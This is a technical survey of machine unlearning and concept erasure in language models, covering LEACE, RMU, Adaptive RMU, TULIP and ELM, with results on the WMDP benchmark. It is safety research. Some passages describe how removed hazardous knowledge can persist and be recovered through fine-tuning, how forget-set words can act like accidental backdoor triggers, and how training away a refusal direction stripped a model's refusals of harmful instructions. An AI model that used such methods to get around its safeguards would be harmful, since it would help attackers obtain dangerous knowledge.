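# Unlearning in language models by editing representations and erasing concepts: LEACE, RMU, Adaptive RMU and ELM

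## Up to 2023: removing a concept from activations with LEACE

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In a language model, that knowledge might be the text of a copyrighted book, a private person's details or the steps for growing a pathogen. One group of methods works through the model's internal state. LEACE, from 2023, edits that state directly. Three methods from 2024 fine-tune the model instead. RMU and Adaptive RMU train it until its state on unwanted text points in a random direction, and ELM trains it to write about a topic as a novice would.

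A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called an activation, hidden state or representation. The vector has 768 numbers in BERT, a small Google model from 2018, and 4,096 in a typical model with seven billion weights. To find out what information an activation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activation, such as whether the current word is a verb.

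An unlearning experiment usually needs two collections of text: a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should still handle as before.

Developers more often train a model to refuse dangerous questions. This takes little compute and does little harm to general ability, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A clever prompt can get past the refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train them away with a modest number of examples. Removing the knowledge would prevent both, but only if the method really removes it and doesn't just hide it.

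### Concept erasure before LEACE

Concept erasure is an older and narrower problem than unlearning. Given a set of activations, each with a label such as the gender of the person in the text, the goal is to edit the activations so that no probe can predict the label from them, while preserving all the other information they contain. Most of the early work was about fairness. For example, a classifier that sorts job applicants should not be able to use gender.

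Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, removes the direction that classifier uses from every vector, then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. They tested it on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors that predates today's language models. Before the edit, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, which is no better than chance, but a network with a single hidden layer still scored 85.0%.

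INLP also deletes more dimensions than it needs to. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat erasure as a game in which one player picks the linear predictor with the least error and the other picks a few dimensions to delete to make that error as large as possible. Their method, RLACE, had to delete only one dimension of BERT's activations to reduce the accuracy of gender prediction on short biographies from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. INLP had to delete about a hundred. The extra deletions also hurt predictions of the person's profession, whose accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.9% with INLP but only to 78.9% with RLACE.

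Spectral attribute removal (SAL), introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), uses no classifiers. It factorises the matrix of covariances between the activations and the label, and keeps only the directions in which that covariance is small.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) supplied an exact condition for success that covers all these methods, and the smallest edit that meets it, both of which the field had lacked.

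### Linear guardedness

Let X be the activation and Z the label. A linear predictor computes b + AX for some vector b and matrix A. X *linearly guards* Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include cross-entropy and squared error, which people usually use to train classifiers.

The definition covers all predictors and all convex losses, so nobody could check it directly. Belrose and colleagues showed that it holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, E[X | Z = i] = E[X].

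Suppose first that the class means are equal. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each class, therefore, replacing every activation by the class mean can only lower the loss or leave it alone:

E[loss(b + AX, Z)] ≥ E[loss(b + A·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[loss(b + A·E[X], Z)]

The last step uses the equality of the means. On the right-hand side, the predictor outputs the constant b + A·E[X] for every input. Every linear predictor therefore does no better than some constant one.

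For the converse, suppose a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. Then the gradient of the loss with respect to A must be zero at A = 0. The gradient's row for class i is P(Z = i)·(E[X] − E[X | Z = i]), which is zero only if the class mean equals the overall mean.

Covariance enters when Z is written as a vector with a 1 in the position of the true class and zeros elsewhere. For coordinate j of the activation and class i,

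Cov(Xⱼ, Zᵢ) = P(Z = i)·(E[Xⱼ | Z = i] − E[Xⱼ])

so equal means and zero covariance are the same condition. This form is the useful one, because covariance behaves simply under linear maps. Write C for the matrix of covariances between X and Z. An affine edit r(x) = Px + b turns it into PC, whatever b is. The edit therefore guards the label exactly when PC = 0. With two classes, C has only one direction, the line that joins the two class means, and P has to flatten that line. Full-strength SAL does this too, so it had reached linear guardedness before anyone had proved it.

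### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, takes the one that moves the activations least in mean squared distance. Let μ be the mean activation, S the covariance matrix of the activations, W the inverse square root of S, and W⁺ the inverse of W (a pseudoinverse if S is singular). Then

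r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of WC span.

The formula has three steps. Multiplying the centred activation by W *whitens* it, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. In this space, LEACE *projects* away the component that covaries with the label. Multiplying by W⁺ then *unwhitens* the result, restoring the original scales and correlations. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same edit is the smallest under every norm that comes from an inner product, so the user doesn't have to choose how to weight the coordinates.

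Whitening matters because the condition PC = 0 determines which direction P must map to zero, but not where P maps everything else. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which only remove that direction. LEACE can also reconstruct part of the removed coordinate from other coordinates that correlate with it.

The paper's appendix gives a small example, shown here with the coordinates swapped. Let x₁ = e + z and x₂ = e, where the label z is +1 or −1 with equal chance and e is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Only x₁ covaries with z. In the whitened space, the direction to remove is (2, −1)/√5, and a point's component along it is x₁ − x₂, which equals z. Unwhitening turns that direction back into (1, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts z from the first coordinate, leaving e, which equals x₂, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 1.

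SAL's orthogonal projection maps the pair to (0, x₂). The mean squared change is 2, the variance of x₁, and the projection removes e from the first coordinate even though e is unrelated to the label. INLP does worse. The best linear predictor of z is x₁ − x₂, so the first round deletes that direction and leaves (x₁ + x₂)/2 = e + z/2 in both coordinates. This still contains the label, so a second round deletes the only remaining direction, leaving zero in both coordinates.

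### What the experiments found

The first test repeated the biography task on BERT, using one last-layer activation per biography. Each biography has a gender label and one of 28 professions. LEACE reduced a linear gender probe's accuracy to chance and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the true-positive-rate gap, which is how much more often the classifier recognises men in a profession, such as surgeons, than women in the same profession. The root mean square of this gap across all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap's correlation with the share of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

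The fairness gain is less solid than these figures suggest. Training a new profession classifier on the edited activations brought accuracy back up to 78.1% and the gap back up to 0.158. The theorem permits this because it guarantees that women and men have the same average activation only over the whole dataset, while the gap is measured within each profession.

The second test is closer to what unlearning would require, because it edits a language model's activations at every layer while the model runs. Belrose and colleagues call the procedure concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so fitting every layer on the unedited model could leave some of the concept behind. They therefore fitted and applied LEACE one layer at a time, starting from the first, and fitted each later layer on activations that already reflected the earlier edits. INLP would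 have removed too many dimensions to work here. To erase part of speech from a single layer of BERT, it removed 360 dimensions and still didn't fully erase it, while LEACE needed only 17.

The concept was again part of speech, labeled by an automatic tagger. The models were LLaMA and Pythia, open models with up to 30 billion weights. The score is the model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The control was deleting a random subspace of the same size. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

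| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The random deletion did almost nothing, so the models depend heavily on linearly encoded information about part of speech. LEACE makes a smaller edit than SAL, which alone would have made part of speech look far more important to LLaMA 7B than it is. But even the smallest possible edit can do a lot of damage. After scrubbing with LEACE, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies does, which suggests that the scrubbing removed more than one grammatical feature. Part of speech is a severe test because nearly every word depends on it, and Belrose and colleagues called for tests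 on much narrower concepts.

Scrubbing with LEACE also caused numerical overflow in some models. LEACE's projection is oblique, so it can lengthen a vector, and in these models the activations grew from layer to layer. The fix was to blend LEACE's matrix with just enough of SAL's to keep the total variance from rising. Both matrices satisfy PC = 0, so any blend of them does too.

### What the guarantee covers

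The proof covers one label over one population. *Null It Out* had already warned that gender can be guarded across a whole dataset but still be detectable within a subset, such as the nurses. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit for two-valued labels. If the label to erase is correlated with the task the activations are meant for, no edit can guard it both overall and within each task group without also wiping out the linear signal for the task. Their experiments used images. In hospital chest X-rays, LEACE hid whether a patient had a chest tube across all patients, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

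The proof also applies only to the data on which LEACE estimated its means and covariances. A linear probe fitted to those data performs at chance by construction, so, as He and colleagues point out, this usual check does not show whether the erasure works on new text.

The most serious limitation is that LEACE protects only against linear classifiers. Suppose a single coordinate x is −1 or +1 with equal chance in class A, and −3 or +3 with equal chance in class B. Both classes have mean 0, but their variances are 1 and 9. The covariance between x and the label is already zero, so LEACE changes nothing. A classifier that computes x² gets 1 for class A and 9 for class B, so it can always tell them apart. Even a linear score can beat chance on data that counts as "guarded". If the classes are equally common, the rule "B if x is above 2" classifies three quarters of the points correctly. The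 theorem is about convex losses, and a linear classifier trained on one gives x zero weight, so it never finds that rule.

Real activations behave like the example. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after RLACE had pushed linear probes on GloVe to chance, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still recovered gender more than 90% of the time. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they too might recover a concept that linear probes can't. The case for using LEACE on deep networks rests on the observation that they tend to store features along straight directions, but this is not guaranteed.

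### Erasing against nonlinear readers

Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could close this gap in general, because in the worst case an activation could contain the label in encrypted form, which no feasible test would detect. Later work has pursued the more modest goal of making the whole distribution of activations similar across classes, and has made good progress.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, searched for a projection that makes the classes' entire distributions match, including their spread and shape. On the BERT biographies, a nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, where chance is 53.5%. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Lowering gender accuracy further, to 54.1%, also reduced profession accuracy to 54.1%.

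*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, which trains a series of small networks. Each network lowers a kernel-based measure of the statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, between activation and concept label. Obliviator brought the accuracy of nonlinear probes close to chance on three datasets, where the best earlier method had stopped 8 to 14 percentage points short. How much task accuracy is lost depends on the model. On the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, profession accuracy dropped only mildly when profession labels guided the erasure.

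Erasing gender from BERT's activations sharply lowered profession accuracy, but a newer method reduced the loss. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses the activation and then reconstructs it. The compressed version must be independent of the label, which the decoder receives separately. With gender accuracy at about 56%, near chance, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator. They also proved that if reconstruction and independence are both perfect, no classifier can find any information about the label. Training achieves neither exactly, and the proof assumes that the label is independent of everything else in the activation. Gender and profession are not independent in these biographies, so for this dataset the evidence of erasure is that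 the probes they tried failed to recover gender.

Like LEACE, these nonlinear erasers can work on the activations of a frozen model. As Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) note in *MidSteer*, a developer can fold an affine edit such as LEACE into the model's weight matrices, where it adds no computation at run time. Folding in the edit does not change what the model has learned, and the theorem does not cover whether further training could bring the erased concept back. The unlearning methods of 2024 change the weights through training, and they start from a body of text, whereas LEACE needs concept labels.

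## 2024: steering activations to a random vector with RMU and Adaptive RMU

Unlearning a whole field, such as virology, requires suitable texts and a way to test whether the model still knows the field. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published both in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with an unlearning method that uses them.

The test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing questions about building weapons would help attackers, so the questions instead cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous kind, borders on it or forms a component of it. Another 122 biology questions were withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights, scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before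 and after unlearning, so the proxy seems reasonable. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Helping one also takes reasoning through many steps, so a model with a high score may still be unable to do it.

### The RMU loss

The first version of the paper, in March 2024, used a method called CUT, which pushed activations on dangerous text in a direction meant to represent a novice. Further tests indicated that the direction hardly mattered and that the gain came from increasing the norm of the activations. Li and colleagues therefore replaced CUT with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which uses a random direction and works equally well.

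RMU fine-tunes the model on a loss with two parts. Let h(t) be the activation for token t at a chosen layer ℓ of the model in training, and h₀(t) the activation at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. Then

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

where u is a fixed random vector of length 1, c is the length of the target and α is the retain weight.

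On Zephyr-7B, ℓ is 7. Each training step runs some forget text through the model and measures how far the layer-7 activations are from c·u. It then runs some retain text through both models and measures how far apart their layer-7 activations are. The gradient of the total loss updates only the feed-forward blocks of layers 5, 6 and 7. Training alternates between biology and cybersecurity for a few hundred steps in all. The layers above 7 never change, but on dangerous text they now receive a long vector unlike what they learned to process. Li and colleagues think this is why the model fails.

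RMU makes u by drawing each entry at random between 0 and 1 and rescaling the result to length 1. Because no entry is negative, two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so the direction of u varies less than the term "random vector" implies.

The coefficient c is 6.5 on Zephyr-7B and 300 on two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B. The retain weight on Zephyr-7B is 1,200, so a squared drift of 0.035 on retain text adds as much to the loss as an activation of zero on forget text, which is at a squared distance of 42.25 from the target. At the first step, the model being trained and the frozen original are identical, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget loss affects the update.

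RMU never trains on the WMDP questions. The biology forget set contains the research papers on which the questions were based, and the cybersecurity forget set contains passages about hacking collected from GitHub. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, since training on similar texts could make the model relearn the removed material.

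### The original results

The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last four rows are subjects within it.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | After RMU | Yi-34B | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
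| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU brought both WMDP scores close to chance while lowering MMLU by about one point. None of the three older methods in the comparison came near that. SCRUB lowered the biology score the most of the three, but only to 43.8%, and it cut MMLU to 51.2%. It also reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU reduced it only to 7.10.

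The MMLU average doesn't show how much accuracy fell in subjects close to the unlearned material. Accuracy on virology fell to chance, although MMLU's virology questions are introductory and harmless. RMU removed too much because Wikitext provides little information about which parts of virology the model should keep.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. Linear probes, trained on half the WMDP questions and tested on the other half, did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated attack called GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply, succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The GCG test used only one prompt from each field, and linear probes, as with LEACE, don't show whether a nonlinear probe could recover the knowledge. Fine-tuning on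 the cybersecurity forget set did restore the score, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

### What the later layers receive

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) examines why RMU fails at later layers. The analysis assumes that unlearning moves every forget token's activation to nearly the same point, h = c·u + ε, where ε is a small normally distributed error with covariance η times the identity matrix.

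Let F stand for everything above layer ℓ, so that F(h) gives the logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token. If ε is small, a first-order approximation gives

F(c·u + ε) ≈ F(c·u) + Jε

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F at c·u. The logits then follow a normal distribution with mean F(c·u) and covariance ηJJᵀ. The mean is the same for every dangerous prompt. The upper layers see the prompt only through layer ℓ, so whatever they can still learn about it is in ε.

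Huu-Tien and colleagues conclude that the model loses confidence in its tokens and therefore gives wrong or nonsensical answers. This conclusion depends on measurements as well as the algebra, because F(c·u) is one fixed list of scores and could strongly favour one token.

They had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions and recorded the highest logit each time. After RMU, these logits were generally lower and closer together. The narrower spread is consistent with a collapse to one point. The lower values are weaker evidence, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The assumption itself holds better when c is large, since the cosine between u and the forget activations moved towards 1 as c grew, meaning the activations nearly lined up. But raising c also lowered MMLU, so a developer would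 not choose the settings that fit the theory best.

The same reasoning explains why GCG failed. If the activation is nearly c·u whatever the prompt, changing a token barely changes the output, and the gradient GCG follows is close to zero. This makes RMU hard to attack with GCG, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

### Adaptive RMU

Li and colleagues had picked early layers by trial and error. Huu-Tien and colleagues tried every layer of Zephyr-7B from the third on, with c fixed at 6.5, and found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at 11 to 31. In the early layers, the norm of the activations on forget data starts below 6.5 and grows towards the target during training. In the later layers, it starts above 6.5 and hardly changes, and the forget loss never converges.

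The paper reports this as an observation. A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. The three trained layers can reach a long target by adding a large vector, but to reach a short one they have to cancel most of what earlier layers added. Deeper layers were also less sensitive to added noise, so disrupting them takes a larger change to the activations.

Adaptive RMU makes the target proportional to the activation it replaces. Its forget loss is

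average of ‖h − β‖h₀‖·u‖²

where β is a constant, and the retain loss stays the same. Take two invented activations, one of length 2 from an early layer and one of length 20 from a deep layer. With c = 6.5, RMU's target is more than three times as long as the first activation but only a third as long as the second. With β = 5, the value in the paper's main results, Adaptive RMU sets targets of length 10 and 100, each five times the original. A developer still has to tune β by hand, but doesn't need a new c for every layer.

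At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, while RMU lowered both to 28.8% in the same experiment. Adaptive RMU's MMLU accuracy was slightly worse, at 55.0% against 56.8%. It improved on RMU more in the layers where RMU had failed. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, its accuracy was 15.6 points lower than RMU's on biology and 9.6 points lower on cybersecurity.

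The results on three other models are less tidy. Each cell gives WMDP biology accuracy, then MMLU accuracy, after Adaptive RMU at that layer.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 54.5 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
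| 15 | 27.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 60.9 | 25.4 / 44.9 |
| 20 | 31.9 / 58.2 | 60.8 / 61.9 | 45.7 / 57.6 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Adaptive RMU works at layer 7 on all three models. It does little on Llama-3-8B at layers 10 to 13 and almost nothing on any model at layer 31. On Mistral-7B, applying it at some middle layers removes the biology knowledge but severely lowers MMLU accuracy. Results can also differ greatly between neighbouring layers. On Yi-6B, biology accuracy is 26.1% after unlearning at layer 7, 63.3% at layer 8 and 26.2% at layer 9. Scaling the target therefore helps, but choosing the layer still takes a search.

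Scaling didn't solve the virology problem either. Li and colleagues had hoped that later methods could use the harmless biology and computing texts to mark what a model should keep. When Huu-Tien and colleagues used those texts as the retain set on Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU stopped working at nearly every layer. At layers 6 and 10 it still brought biology accuracy close to chance, but MMLU fell to about 30%. The forget and retain texts share much of their vocabulary, and RMU seems to need the two sets to look different in order to disrupt the right material.

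### Harmless questions with the wrong word in them

If RMU sorts text partly by vocabulary, a forget-set word in a harmless question could trigger the unlearning behavior. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested this by replacing one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. This should not make a question harder for a model that can already answer it, and the original Zephyr-7B's accuracy rose slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%. After RMU, the same change lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 47.3%. After Adaptive RMU, it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 43.3%.

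Huu-Tien and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model. Here the developer creates the trigger by accident when teaching the model to link certain words to a disruptive activation. Their analysis predicts that longer targets make the problem worse, and accuracy on the altered questions did fall as c or β rose. This is a disadvantage of unlearning at deep layers, which need long targets.

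Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise to the frozen model's activations on retain text, so the retain loss trains the updated model to match h₀ + δ instead of h₀. With it, accuracy on the altered questions rose to 52.3% for RMU and 56.6% for Adaptive RMU. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU barely changed, and WMDP accuracy rose by less than two points.

The theory behind the remedy is weaker than these results. The paper derives the probability that the noise cancels the effect of a forget-set word, but by its formula that probability can never exceed one half. If the noise enters at the layer where the retain loss is computed, it doesn't change the average gradient of a squared loss, so the benefit must come from the randomness of individual training steps. Another drawback is that models trained with the noise relearned the removed material faster.

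### Giving the target a meaning

The direction of the target has little effect on WMDP scores, as CUT's replacement by RMU had suggested, but Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond forgetting* that it has a large effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. They trained a linear probe to separate, for example, true answers from false ones, and used the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as a concept vector v. Their forget loss pulls activations towards h₀ + c·v.

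With a truthfulness vector, Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With a random vector, the TruthfulQA score was 38.4%. With a vector for positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B correctly classified 43.9% of negative film reviews, down from 82.5%.

The most striking result came from a refusal vector, which made Llama-3-8B refuse 100% of a set of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%, while its MMLU score dropped only from 63.8% to 62.5%. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. Training the model instead to remove the refusal direction from its forget activations reduced its refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. None of these reviews or instructions came from the forget set, so training on Wikitext did not confine the change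 to the intended subject.

RMU's target, c·u, contains nothing of the original activation. The target h₀ + c·v adds a long vector to the original activation, so subtracting that vector would recover it. Even with a random vector in place of v, WMDP accuracy on Zephyr-7B fell to 25.6%. Adding a long vector can therefore be enough to make the score collapse without the later layers losing the information, and Huu-Tien and colleagues concede that their method may only mask knowledge rather than erase it.

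### Choosing the layer for each input

RMU and Adaptive RMU both act at one layer for the whole forget set. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that no single layer fits every input. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on invented facts about fictitious authors, and another, the oracle, on the same data without the facts to forget. They ran the oracle on questions about the missing facts, but replaced its activation at one layer with the first model's. This swap raised the share of answer tokens the oracle predicted from 61% to 100%. The share was already high without the swap because many of the tokens are easy to guess from context. So the answer is already complete at some middle layer, and later layers can turn it into output without having learned the facts. The layer where the answer is complete varies widely from token to token.

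A developer has no oracle to identify the layer, so TULIP estimates it with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from the middle of the network to show which token already scores highest. TULIP picks the earliest layer from which the correct token remains the top prediction. At that layer, it trains the activation to be orthogonal to the token's vector in the output matrix. This removes only the component that favours the answer, rather than overwhelming the whole activation. A retain loss at every layer protects the rest.

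On Zephyr-7B, TULIP lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0% and left MMLU at 52.8%. In the same experiment, RMU lowered WMDP biology only to 45.2%, with MMLU at 51.2%. But Li and colleagues had reported better results for RMU on the same model than TULIP achieved, with 31.2% on WMDP biology and 57.1% on MMLU. The set-ups differ, and RMU depends so much on its layer and coefficient that poor tuning could make it look worse than it is, so the WMDP comparison doesn't show which method is better.

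The evidence for choosing layers separately is stronger on the fictitious authors, where Kim and colleagues kept RMU's loss and changed only where it applied. They scored forgetting with the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's answers with the oracle's, so higher is better. RMU's score rose from 0.09 to 0.39 and the model's general ability barely changed, though this was a single run. TULIP averaged 0.89 over three runs, but only 0.30 after they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. They suspect that removing a single direction changes the weights too little for the effect to remain after rounding.

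When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the TULIP model often gave a plausible wrong name, as the oracle did. The RMU model sometimes gave the real name and sometimes produced broken text. The text breaks because RMU steers activations toward a meaningless vector. ELM, introduced in October 2024, was designed to address this problem.

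## October 2024: training a model to write as a novice with ELM

RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, whereas *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) derives the training target from the model itself. A language model can continue a text as an expert or a novice would, so it can also be used to estimate which of the two a given text sounds like. The paper's method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses that estimate to calculate which next tokens a novice would be more likely to write, and trains the model to make those tokens more probable. The idea comes from image generators, where a similar calculation steers a picture towards or away from a description. Gandikota and Bau had already used it to erase concepts from image generators.

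### Deriving the target

Let P(X) be the original model's probability for a text X. Putting a sentence such as "You are an expert in bioweapons" in front of the text gives a different probability, P(X | expert), and a novice's introduction gives P(X | novice). By Bayes' rule,

P(expert | X) = P(X | expert) · P(expert) / P(X)

and the same holds for the novice. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(X):

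P(novice | X) / P(expert | X) = constant · P(X | novice) / P(X | expert)

The left side is the judgement: how much more X sounds like a novice than an expert. The right side needs no separate classifier, because the model already supplies both probabilities. ELM multiplies the original probability by this ratio, raised to a power η:

target(X) ∝ P(X) · [P(X | novice) / P(X | expert)]^η

Rescaling the target probabilities to add up to 1 removes the constant. In training, the formula applies to one next token at a time.

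Suppose the next token can only be a technical term or an everyday word. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the novice 0.2 and 0.8, and the expert 0.8 and 0.2. With η = 1, the technical term gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the everyday word 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Dividing each weight by the sum of the two gives target probabilities of about 0.09 and 0.91.

The paper uses η = 500, which makes the target far more extreme. In the example, the technical term's probability now has about 600 zeros after the decimal point. Even tiny differences between the novice's and the expert's probabilities now have a large effect. Suppose the original model and the novice both give two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while the expert gives them 0.61 and 0.39. Setting η = 1 would barely change the original probabilities, but η = 500 reduces the first token's to about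 one in a billion.

Taken literally, the target puts nearly all the probability on whichever token has the highest novice-to-expert ratio, however unlikely that token was at first. That token may not make a good sentence, since a word can be rare for a novice and even rarer for an expert. Gandikota and colleagues found that lower values of η erased less but also did less harm to general ability.

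### Three losses and a small adapter

ELM fine-tunes the model on a weighted sum of three losses:

- The *erase loss* is the cross-entropy between the model's next-token probabilities on forget text and the target above.
- The *retain loss* is the cross-entropy between its probabilities on retain text and those of the original model.
- The *fluency loss* trains the model on what to write after a prompt about the erased topic.

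The original model, guided by the same novice-to-expert formula, generates the text for the fluency loss. Gandikota and colleagues take a prompt from the forget set, add a stock sentence that calls the topic harmful and proposes "something more fun and interesting", and have the guided model continue from there. ELM then trains only on the continuation, so it does not train the model to write the dangerous prompt.

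The biology forget set has 5,000 passages and the cybersecurity one has 1,000, each at most 700 characters long. On Zephyr-7B, the training changes only layers 4 to 7, nearly the same layers as RMU. It uses low-rank adapters, which leave each weight matrix W₀ frozen and add a product BA of two thin matrices. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so adapting a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀, which keeps the model the same size as before.

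Training a small adapter also preserves more of the model's general knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the full layers instead, accuracy on WMDP biology fell to 25.4%, but accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 58.5% to 45.2%. With adapters, accuracy was 29.7% on WMDP biology and 56.6% on MMLU. The adapter's rank made no clear difference.

All three of ELM's losses compare output probabilities, whereas RMU's losses measure distances between activations. The gradient passes back from the output through the frozen upper layers, and the adapters learn whatever change in layers 4 to 7 brings the output closer to the target. ELM is meant to erase a whole concept, but the concept is defined only by the forget texts and the expert and novice introductions. Unlike LEACE, ELM has no theorem establishing what should happen to the activations, so Gandikota and colleagues had to measure that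 afterwards.

### The four criteria and the main results

Gandikota and colleagues judged erasure by four criteria. *Innocence* means neither questions nor probes reveal the removed knowledge. *Specificity* means the model's other abilities don't change. *Seamlessness* means the model still writes fluently when the erased topic comes up; they write that the model should "act like it has never heard of it". *Robustness* means attacks on the model don't recover the knowledge.

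To measure seamlessness, they had the edited model continue prompts from the forget set, then tested how well a different language model predicted the continuations. The score, called reverse perplexity, is lower for more predictable text. A score of 10 means the second model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The other columns in the table give accuracy in percent.

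| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
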